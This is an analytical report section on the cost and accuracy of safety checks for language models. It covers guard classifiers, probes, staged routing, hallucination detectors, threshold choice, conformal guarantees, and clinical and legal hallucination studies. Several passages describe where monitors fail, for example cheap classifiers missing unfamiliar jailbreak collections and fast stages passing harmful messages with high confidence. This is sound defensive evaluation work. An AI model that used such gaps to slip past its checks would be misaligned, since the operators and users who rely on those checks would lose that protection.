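The low-compute classifier's main weakness was jailbreak collections outside its training data, where it caught only 27% of the harmful messages, while the 2-billion-parameter model caught 67%. Saving computation on each message is of little use if users soon find wordings that the classifier doesn't recognise.

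A staged system is meant to save money by sending only uncertain cases to a check that uses more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one in which a probe scores every case and a language model judges those with scores between two thresholds. The distance between the thresholds determines how much time and computation the language model adds. For example, if a 5 ms probe sends 10% of messages to a language model that takes 500 ms, the average overhead is 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 55 ms. But the checks delay one message in ten by 505 ms, so an operator needs to look at the 95th percentile as well as the average.

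Staging works only if the faster check has low confidence when it is wrong. The second stage of a three-stage system built by Majhi and colleagues passed 72% of the harmful messages from unfamiliar sources with high confidence, so the GPU model never received them. The system's F1 was 57%, against 98% for the GPU model alone. On familiar sources, the system's F1 was 91%, still below the 96% or more that its second and third stages each achieved alone. Its first stage, a list of text patterns, decided 18% of those cases and probably made errors that the later stages would have avoided.

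A check that needs little computation can also trigger a correction that needs much more. The SingProbe team developed a method that steers a medical model's text away from dangerous advice by running a second version of the model in parallel. Running both versions throughout raised the average response time from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds. The team estimates that running the second version for at most 64 tokens after the probe raises an alarm would reduce this to 39.2 seconds.

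### The cost of detecting hallucinations

Methods that compare several answers, such as semantic entropy, take a lot of time and computation because the model has to write each answer separately. It can reuse its work on the prompt, but decoding takes 7.5 of the shop's 7.9 seconds. Writing five answers one after another would take 0.4 + 5 × 7.5 = 37.9 seconds. Writing them simultaneously would be faster but would still take about five times the decoding work of a single answer, and the customer would have to wait for the longest answer to finish before the system could compare them.

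Comparing several answers can take a detector longer than generating them. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) timed a detector that generates four extra answers and uses a language model to judge which ones agree in meaning. The five answers form ten pairs, and the detector checks each pair in both directions. The answers were short, and the researchers processed each one independently.

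| Model | Answer alone | With four more answers and comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 s | 13.73 s | 34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.35 s | 10.00 s | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.12 s | 42.04 s | 7 |

Writing five answers with Llama-3.1-8B should take about 2 seconds, so comparing them probably accounts for most of the other 12. Running the comparisons in parallel, or using a smaller model for them, would shorten that time. The ratio is lower for the 70B model mainly because a single answer takes much longer.

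Fujikawa and Sato's own detector uses hidden states from a single answer and adds a median of 0.5% to the response time. Its AUC on short questions was similar to that of the slow method. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports an overhead of about 2% for another detector of this kind, at 12.6 ms per question in batches of 256.

Detectors that use hidden states can still add substantial overhead. *HalluSAE* (2026) compares several detectors against a baseline of running the model alone. Perplexity brings the total to 1.1 times the baseline, and SelfCheckGPT with five samples brings it to 5 times. The paper's own detector, which first converts hidden states into a larger set of features, brings it to 2.3 times. Applying it to every layer brings the total to 7.2 times, more than writing five answers.

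SingProbe's hallucination score comes from the same small classifier as its harm score, so a system that already computes one can get the other with almost no extra time or computation. The hallucination score is a weaker detector than the harm score. On answers that Ling-3.0-flash wrote during the test, its AUC averaged 0.73 over seven datasets, and on one set of reasoning questions it was 0.49, no better than guessing.

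### What a low figure leaves out

Overhead per request excludes the time and computation needed to build the check. Fujikawa and Sato's detector trains in a few minutes, but that figure excludes the time needed to generate and label thousands of answers. ToRA's training data had more than 200,000 labels. A probe is also built for one model. The SingProbe team has released versions for 29 open models, but an operator that retrains its model or switches to another may need a new probe and a new accuracy test.

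A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use a probe on it. The company can instead run a separate guard, or have a second, open model process the finished answer and read the second model's states, as *Grounding Probes* does in 60 to 198 ms. A separate model also needs more memory than a probe. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), systems with a probe peaked at 6.5 to 7 GB of memory, while systems with a separate guard peaked at 8 to 22.8 GB.

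Checks may add more time on a busy machine than tests with a single request suggest. ToRA requires 41% more arithmetic than the model alone but adds only about 3% to the time per token, because memory speed limits decoding and a GPU serving one user has spare arithmetic capacity. With many users there is less spare capacity, and Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that ToRA's advantage may shrink too. Majhi and colleagues also timed one request at a time, as did Artificial Analysis in its comparison of guard models. SingProbe's measurements go up to 32 simultaneous requests, where its overhead was more than double that for one request but still below 0.5%.

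A separate guard can become a bottleneck even if it is fast. If the shop's guard takes 150 ms per message and handles one at a time, it can process 6.7 messages per second. If ten arrive per second, 200 are waiting after a minute, and a new message waits 30 seconds before its check begins. The shop's test under light traffic measured only the 150 ms check, not this wait.

The operator also has to decide what happens if the check doesn't respond. Cloudflare's service blocks the request if the operator has set any category of harm to "block". If the setting is "flag", the request goes through unchecked.

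## Turning the costs of errors and delay into thresholds

An operator can calculate when a check should flag a message by comparing the cost of a false alarm, F, with the cost of a miss, M. Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so flagging costs (1 − p) × F on average. Letting it through costs p × M on average. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which gives

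p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the shop should block any message whose probability of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. That includes a message that is 97% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001) derives the same rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

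The table applies the rule to the shop's 1,000 messages, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Flag if the probability of harm exceeds | Total cost at score threshold 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 155 | 48 | 30 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 167 | 88 | 110 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 302 | 538 | 1,010 |

The best score threshold is different for each cost ratio. F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.8, but this has the lowest cost of the three thresholds only if a miss costs less than 2.8 times as much as a false alarm.

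### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule requires true probabilities, but a check's scores may not be calibrated. In the shop's data, 0.4% of messages scoring up to 0.3 were harmful, compared with 5.8% of those scoring between 0.3 and 0.5, so a 2% probability of harm corresponds to a score of roughly 0.3, not 0.02. Elkan recommends finding the cut-off from data in this way when a classifier ranks items well but gives scores that are too extreme. Flores, Smith and colleagues add in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) that scores can be inaccurate as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

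Operators rarely know the costs exactly, but a range may be enough. If a miss costs 20 to 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is between 4.8% and 1%, and the shop should use a cutoff score of about 0.3 throughout that range. If a miss costs only 2 to 5 times as much, the threshold is between 33% and 17%. About 26% of the messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 are harmful, which falls between those thresholds, so the shop would have to estimate the cost more precisely before deciding whether to flag them. Choosing the most accurate check doesn't avoid the question, because accuracy gives both errors equal weight, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out.

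The rule also assumes that the operator can decide on each message separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes this case from one with a fixed quota. If employees have time to review only 40 messages a day, the shop should send them the 40 with the highest scores, whatever the cost ratio.

Correct decisions can have costs too. The general threshold is A / (A + H), where A is the extra cost of flagging an acceptable message instead of passing it, and H is the extra cost of passing a harmful message instead of flagging it. If an employee reviews every flagged message at a cost of 1, a false alarm costs 2 and a correct flag costs 1. A is then 2 and H is 49, so the threshold is 2 / (2 + 49) = 3.9%, about double the original.

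Costs may also vary from one item to the next. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent card payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%. A shop could similarly use a lower threshold for answers about battery safety than for answers about opening hours.

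### Answering a question or passing it on

A company can use the same comparison to decide when an assistant should abstain. Open rubrics give the penalty for a wrong answer in points, but a company can give it in money. Suppose a wrong answer about a refund costs a shop $20 on average, and passing the question to an employee costs $3. The assistant should answer if the probability of an error is below 3/20, or 15%. If employees also get 2% of these questions wrong, passing one on costs an average of $3.40, and the threshold rises to 17%.

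Whether declining to answer saves money depends on whether it replaces wrong answers or correct ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two models that each gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of its questions. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30% and Gemma-2-9B on 59%, and the whole difference came from Llama declining more often. Llama would be cheaper for any company where a declined question costs less than a wrong answer.

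An assistant can have more than these two options. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a second search or a qualified partial answer when only one detail, such as a date, is missing. The operator can estimate the average cost of each option and choose the one with the lowest.

### A weighted sum or fixed limits

The calculation can also include delay. Suppose the shop counts a miss as 50, a false alarm as 1 and each second a customer waits for a check as 0.05. It compares four hypothetical checks on 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

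| Check | Recall | False positive rate | Average added delay | First tokens within 1 s | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5% | 0.05 s | 99% | 1,575 |
| B | 85% | 0.9% | 0.2 s | 96% | 939 |
| C | 92% | 1.1% | 0.3 s | 97% | 659 |
| D | 96% | 0.8% | 0.7 s | 90% | 629 |

D has the lowest weighted cost, although one customer in ten waits more than a second for the first token. The shop could instead require at most 1% false alarms and at least 95% of first tokens within one second, then choose the option with the highest recall. Only A and B meet both limits, and B has the higher recall, so the shop would choose B.

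The argument for using a weighted sum instead of limits is that limits don't account for how much the operator gives up to meet them. C exceeds the limit on false alarms by a tenth of a point, but it catches 7 more harmful messages than B, with about 20 more false alarms. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tried hard cut-offs for false positive rates and dropped them because the sudden jumps were confusing.

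Weighted sums have the opposite weakness, because the result depends on weights that nobody knows precisely. If the weight for a second of waiting is 0.06 instead of 0.05, C's total becomes lower than D's. Fixed limits don't need exact weights, and an outsider can check whether a system meets them.

Weights on error rates are also easy to misread as weights on individual errors. To set the threshold for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, the Google DeepMind team gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because attacks are rare, one miss can still count for more than one false alarm under these weights. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a million prompts would include 1,000 attacks. Raising the false positive rate by 0.1 points would then add about 1,000 false alarms, and raising the miss rate by 1 point would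 add 10 misses. These two changes carry equal weight, so one miss would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

The team originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it after seeing very high miss rates. For the probe the paper studies most closely, the change cut the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false positive rate on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weights therefore partly reflect which results the team found acceptable, not only an independent estimate of costs.

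A deeper objection is that some harms should not have a price. At the shop's prices, 1,000 seconds of waiting cost as much as one miss, so saving 10,000 customers a tenth of a second each would justify letting one more harmful message through. That trade may be reasonable for swearing, but few people would accept it for messages that encourage suicide. Artificial Analysis notes that in fields such as child safety, a single miss can be unacceptable.

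Fixed limits still involve a trade-off. A shop that chooses B over C accepts 7 more misses to avoid about 20 false alarms and some delay, even if it never assigns weights to them. An operator that demands zero misses has to block almost everything. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum recall for the most serious harms, measure that recall separately, and use a weighted sum to choose among the checks that meet the minimum.

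### A fast check followed by a slow one

Operators can reduce delay by sending only some messages to a slow check. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends small classifiers as a first stage for all traffic, because large guard models outperform them mainly on model responses, some languages and ambiguous cases.

Suppose the shop runs a 20 ms check on 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and sends the most suspicious 10% to a second check that takes 900 ms. Without checks, the first token arrives after 400 ms.

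| | Cleared by the fast check | Sent to the slow check | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Added delay | 20 ms | 920 ms | 110 ms on average |
| Time to first token, if not blocked | 420 ms | 1,320 ms | 510 ms on average |

The average wait for a first token is 510 ms, but the 95th and 99th percentiles are about 1,320 ms. Only 90% of customers would get a first token within a second, so the system would fail the shop's 95% limit. Of the 1,000 customers who wait longer, 910 sent acceptable messages. To meet the limit, the shop would have to send no more than 5% of messages to the second check, or find one that takes less than 580 ms.

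Combined recall is the share of harmful messages that the fast check sends on, multiplied by the slow check's recall on those messages. If the fast check sends on 90% of harmful messages and the slow check catches 95% of those, combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Even a perfect slow check would raise it only to 90%.

With two thresholds, the fast check can also block the clearest violations and send on only the cases that score between the thresholds. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) compared the two designs on 1,000 texts written for a fictional medical assistant, half of them breaking its rules. A small classifier on the company's own server took 39 ms, and a language model in the cloud took 569 ms. The delays for combined systems in the table are calculated from those two timings.

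| System | Recall | Sent to the cloud | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 98.2% | none | 39 ms |
| Cloud model alone | 98.6% | all | 569 ms |
| One threshold, at 0.5 | 96.8% | 49.3% | 319 ms |
| Two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.8 | 99.4% | 1.9% | 50 ms |
| Two thresholds, 0.05 and 0.95 | 98.8% | 6.2% | 74 ms |

With one threshold, the combined system had lower recall than either the classifier or the cloud model alone. The classifier cleared 9 violations on its own, and the cloud model cleared 7 others that the classifier had correctly flagged. With two thresholds, the cloud model could no longer overturn the classifier's most confident flags.

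A faster first check can make the whole system slower if it sends more texts to the cloud. Broyde and Joshi also tested a classifier that took 5 ms but gave uncertain scores more often. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, it sent 16.1% of texts to the cloud, and the average delay was about 97 ms. With the same thresholds, the 39 ms classifier sent 3.1%, and the average delay was about 57 ms.

These results come from generated texts, and the recall figures differ by only a few of the 500 violations. Broyde and Joshi did not measure delays in live traffic, where far fewer messages would break the rules. The Gemini probe team found a similar benefit in another field. Sending about 8% of prompts to a language model gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars were wide.

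A wider band between the thresholds can send more of the fast check's mistakes to the slow check. In the three-stage system that Majhi and colleagues built, tripling the band's width raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 48% to 57% and added 3.5 ms to the average delay. It made almost no difference on familiar attacks.

### Learning which messages need the larger check

Sending every uncertain case to a larger guard model wastes time when the larger model would be wrong too. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small program, called a router, to predict when a larger guard would correct a smaller one. They ran the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on labelled examples and marked the cases that only the larger guard got right. The router learned to recognise these cases from the smaller guard's hidden states.

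On the WildGuardMix test, the small guard had an F1 of 67%, the large one 71% and the router 73%. Perfect routing would have reached 81% while using the large guard's verdict for only 5% of examples. Across six datasets, the router sent about 20% of examples to the large guard and averaged an F1 of 75.5%, compared with 67% for the small guard and 75% for the large one. Processing the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts took 33 seconds with the small guard, 149 with the large one and 75 with the router. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original code formatted some of the small guard's inputs incorrectly.

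A higher F1 may still be the wrong goal. On WildGuardMix, the router missed about 5 more harmful examples than the small guard alone and raised about 55 fewer false alarms. If a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the small guard alone is the better choice there. Lee and colleagues trained the router to correct both kinds of error without weighting them by severity, so an operator who considers one kind worse would need to change the training or the routing threshold. The router also depends on training examples that resemble the operator's traffic.

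### Guarantees for systems that may abstain

Some methods set a threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a stated limit. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for language models used as graders, for example by keeping errors to 5% of the verdicts it accepts. A weak model can also meet the limit by abstaining more often.

The shop could label a sample of answers and choose the most lenient threshold with no more than 5% errors, but the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. If 20 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate at one fixed threshold is at most 5%, the shop could allow no more than 12 errors in 400.

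The more thresholds an operator tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies. An operator can list the candidate thresholds in advance and apply a stricter test to each, or choose a threshold on one set of labelled examples and test it on another. Both remedies require that the operator not change any part of the system after seeing the test labels.

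This error rate is hard to control because a more lenient threshold can raise or lower it. With a 5% limit, it takes 19 correct answers to offset each wrong one, and the next few answers that a more lenient threshold lets in may be correct or wrong. Standard conformal risk control, a widely used method for setting thresholds with a guarantee, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows very large.

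*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that an earlier method can exceed its own error limit. The paper's alternative starts from a strict threshold that has passed a separate test with some margin, then loosens it to accept a limited number of extra answers. When the margin is small, the method can accept few or no extra answers.

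"Guaranteed" can suggest more than these methods deliver:

- The guarantee from Wang and colleagues is an average over possible calibration samples as well as future questions, so the threshold that one operator obtains may still exceed the limit.
- A 5% average can conceal a group of users or questions with far more errors, just as an overall false positive rate can.
- The limit applies to errors as the labels define them. If a grader wrongly marks false answers as correct, the guarantee does not cover those errors.
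- A system can meet its limit by answering very little. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), error control held with small calibration sets, but the system accepted fewer answers on the harder of two datasets.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives separate guarantees for how often a model answers and how often its answers are correct. Its method did best in the paper's comparison, but only 75% of its answers were correct on average over six datasets. An operator therefore needs to check what error rate a guarantee allows, not only whether a guarantee exists.

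### When to reset a threshold

A threshold can become wrong even if the costs stay the same. Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated when 5% of messages are harmful, and the shop flags any message that scores above 2%. If the share of harmful messages falls to 0.5%, the correction for prevalence described earlier, which both Elkan and Flores et al. give, multiplies each message's odds of being harmful by 0.095. To keep flagging at a true probability of 2%, the shop must raise the score threshold from 2% to about 17%. If the share of harmful messages varies between 0.5% and 5%, the scores need to be calibrated across that range.

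The correction assumes that harmful and acceptable messages each look the same as before. When they don't, a threshold can fail badly, as the Gemini probes show. The team set thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on some prompts close to a million tokens long. One probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. Another wrongly flagged 1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long ones. In such cases the operator may need to retrain the check, because moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

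Changing the model has similar effects. A new assistant may write longer answers or express more confidence, so a hallucination score that once meant a 15% chance of error may now mean 30%. The statistical guarantees also no longer hold, because they require calibration examples drawn from the same population as the answers users receive.

A change in traffic can also lengthen delays in a two-stage system. If ten messages arrive per second and the shop sends 5% to its 900 ms check, one copy of that check receives 0.5 messages per second and can handle 1.1. If a product recall brings many ambiguous questions and the share rises to 15%, the check receives 1.5 messages per second, so the queue keeps growing.

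An operator can track the share of messages that a check flags or sends on without having to label any of them. A sudden change in this share is a reason to label a new sample. The share can also stay constant while misses and false alarms both rise, so the operator should label a random sample at regular intervals and after every change of model, check or policy. An operator who records the costs used to set the threshold can recalculate it from each new sample.

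## What particular uses and laws require

The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, and that depends on what people do with the output. A doctor signs a note, a lawyer relies on a citation, and a caller hears an answer once and acts on it. The table compares three uses, and its delays are rough judgements based on how people work with each product.

| Use | Failure that matters most | Metric that captures it | Metric that misleads | Tolerable delay |
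|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical consultations | an invented or missing fact that changes treatment | serious hallucinations and serious omissions per note, counted separately | hallucinated sentences as a share of all sentences | up to about a minute |
| Legal research and drafting | a real source cited for something it does not support | share of answers with a false or wrongly sourced statement | share of citations that lead to a real case | seconds for a question, minutes for a memo |
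| Public chat or voice service | hate speech that gets through, or ordinary users cut off | recall at a fixed share of wrongly interrupted conversations | accuracy | about half a second for text, one or two seconds for speech |

### Clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or procedure between them. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.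 A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a clinic that measured only hallucinations would overlook 77% of the errors that could change treatment. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients, which is true when a single hallucination is compared with a single omission.

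The two percentages also have different denominators. The average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29. Much of a consultation is small talk that doesn't belong in a note. If only half of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the omission rate among those would be 6.9%.

About 30% of the hallucinations were "negations", which contradict something in the consultation. For example, a note might include an instruction to continue a medicine that the doctor had just stopped. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, where colleagues and patients look for instructions.

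Error counts varied widely between procedures. The table shows four of them, each tested on 25 notes.

| Procedure | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured prompt with more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed form to fill in, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

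The overall rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad procedures, so it isn't the rate of any one product. Listing the facts first accounted for 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. The zero in the last row is weak evidence because, by the rule for tests that find no failures, up to about 12% of notes could contain a major omission. The team also revised its prompts after seeing earlier results, so the system might do worse on new consultations.

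According to the paper, the best procedures made fewer errors than doctors do, but this compares the model's major errors with human errors of every severity. The human figures come from an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note. When minor omissions are included, the last two procedures left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, much closer to the human figure. In one of the team's own experiments, clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the first prompts.

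Asgari and colleagues also graded major errors by risk, using a method adapted from one for medical devices. It combines how often an error occurs with the worst harm it could do, on a five-step scale from minor injury or inconvenience to the deaths of several patients. A rare error that could kill someone can therefore count for more than a frequent but harmless one. However, the lowest frequency level is below 1%, and 25 notes are too few to show that an error is that rare, which would take about 300 notes without a single case.

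Few studies of medical summaries assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 of them in which only one analysed risks to patients. The hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. But 99 trivial errors and one missing penicillin allergy would have a low average too, so a hospital also needs to know how many errors were serious.

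A doctor usually reads the note after the consultation, so the text does not need to stream. The system has perhaps a minute for extra checks before the next patient comes in and the doctor's memory of the conversation starts to fade. But more processing does not guarantee a better note, since listing the facts first gave poor results.

### Legal research

A lawyer needs a correct answer and a source that supports it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave no source. The fifth column below leaves out incomplete answers.

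| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated / (accurate + hallucinated) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half | 175 words |

About half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated. Its hallucination rate across all questions was almost as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it left most questions without a full answer, since it searches only articles by the vendor's own lawyers. GPT-4, which had no search tool, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

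Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over its words, 350-word answers would have a hallucination rate of about 26%. By this rough calculation, length explains about half the gap between the two tools.

The vendors had made much stronger claims. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. These claims can be true if a hallucination means only an invented case. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so a count of invented cases would not include this error. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. A lawyer has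 to read the cited case to find errors like these, because looking it up shows only that it exists.

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that professional work has a different standard from public benchmarks. An answer may name the right doctrine but apply it wrongly, or reach a defensible conclusion but leave out an important issue. The Stanford-led study would not have penalised such an omission, because Magesh and colleagues labelled partly correct answers as correct. Two graders also disagreed on about 15% of 48 sampled answers, so small differences between tools mean little.

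LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study it discusses seems to cover older versions of the West and Lexis products. The study's definitions remain useful, but its percentages do not describe what a law firm would buy today.

Newer tests require models to produce whole documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced 1,250 tasks from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. In one task, an agent has to find the contracts that a company sale would affect and write a report for the deal team. The grader checks the report against 57 criteria, such as whether it identifies a particular clause and calculates the financial exposure. The agent gets credit only if the report meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80%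 useful, because the missing two could change the deal.

Under this rule, a model can meet nearly all the criteria and still score low. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run of the benchmark, found that Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If every task had 57 criteria and failures were independent, a model with that pass rate would complete about 12% of tasks. The higher actual figure suggests that failures cluster in some tasks.

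A document can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, developed with Harvey, therefore also checks each document against the task's source files. One material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations do not affect the score. The table shows four of the 15 leading configurations in early December 2026.

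| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Of the 15 models tested, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but ranked tenth, with more than 50 times as many material hallucinations per task as the leader. A firm that chose by criteria met would pick the model most likely to mislead its lawyers. The test has only 120 tasks, so the leader's score has a margin of error of about seven points. The large differences in hallucinations are better evidence than the exact ranking.

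All-or-nothing scoring has a drawback too. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices, so a report with one formatting fault can score the same as one with an invented contract clause. A lawyer who reviews every draft could fix the formatting in a minute. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of documents that miss at most one or two criteria, with the same penalty for material hallucinations. That figure is more useful to a firm that treats the output as a draft.

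Lawyers can wait for work of this kind. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported that the leader in May, Claude Opus 4.7, took about 22 minutes and cost $51 per task. Agents that checked and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score was 7.1%. Checking and revising may therefore be worth the extra time, although better agents may simply revise more. Longer runs do not always produce better work. In Vals AI's test, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open both completed 25% of the tasks, but one took six minutes per task and the other almost four hours.

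### Public chat and voice

A public service has to stop hate speech without blocking ordinary users, and it has much less time for checks. Accuracy is an especially misleading measure here. On average, 0.7% of messages in the Twitter samples described earlier were hateful. At that rate, a guard that flagged nothing would be right 99.3% of the time.

False alarms add up over a conversation. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 9.6% of acceptable ten-message conversations. To keep that share at about 1%, the operator needs a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. That limit is demanding, since the three streaming guards compared earlier caught only 49% to 61% of harmful responses at ten times that rate. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among people who write or speak in a certain way, so the guard would interrupt fewer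 conversations but would interrupt the same people repeatedly.

Many voice systems convert speech to text before the guard checks it, which adds a possible source of error. Transcription errors on accented speech can turn a harmless word into a slur or hide a real one. A test that starts with typed messages would miss these errors. To measure their effect, an operator can run the guard on both automatic and human transcripts of the same recordings and count how often the verdict changes.

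People notice silence more in speech than in a chat window. In conversation they usually reply within a fraction of a second, and a caller who hears nothing may start speaking again. The invented timings below show how long the shop's customers might wait if they phoned the assistant, with an input check running alongside the model.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait to be sure that the caller has finished | 300 ms |
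| Transcribe the end of the question | 150 ms |
| Produce the first token | 400 ms |
| Finish a first sentence of 15 tokens | 350 ms |
| Check that sentence | 150 ms |
| Turn it into speech | 150 ms |
| Total | 1,500 ms |

The time to first token, 400 ms, would make the service seem almost four times as fast as it is. The better measure is the time from the end of the caller's speech to the first audible word, at a high percentile. If the system checked the full 301-token answer before speaking, the caller would hear nothing for about 8.7 seconds.

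After the first sentence, however, output checks can run without delaying the caller. At 150 words per minute, the assistant needs 90 seconds to speak an answer that the model writes in about 8. While the caller listens to the first sentence for four or five seconds, the system can write, check and voice the next one in under a second. A voice service can therefore use a slower, more accurate output check than the short opening delay suggests, provided the first sentence is short. A faster model would do little to shorten the opening delay, because halving the time per output token would bring the first word forward by only 175 ms.

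### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

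This leaves providers much freedom in how they report accuracy. If a high-risk legal tool had Gemini 4 Argon's results, its provider could declare an accuracy of 96% if it counted criteria or 27% if it counted tasks. A buyer would need to know the denominator, the test material and how abstentions were treated to interpret either figure.

The obligation does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists the accuracy requirements among the postponed duties.

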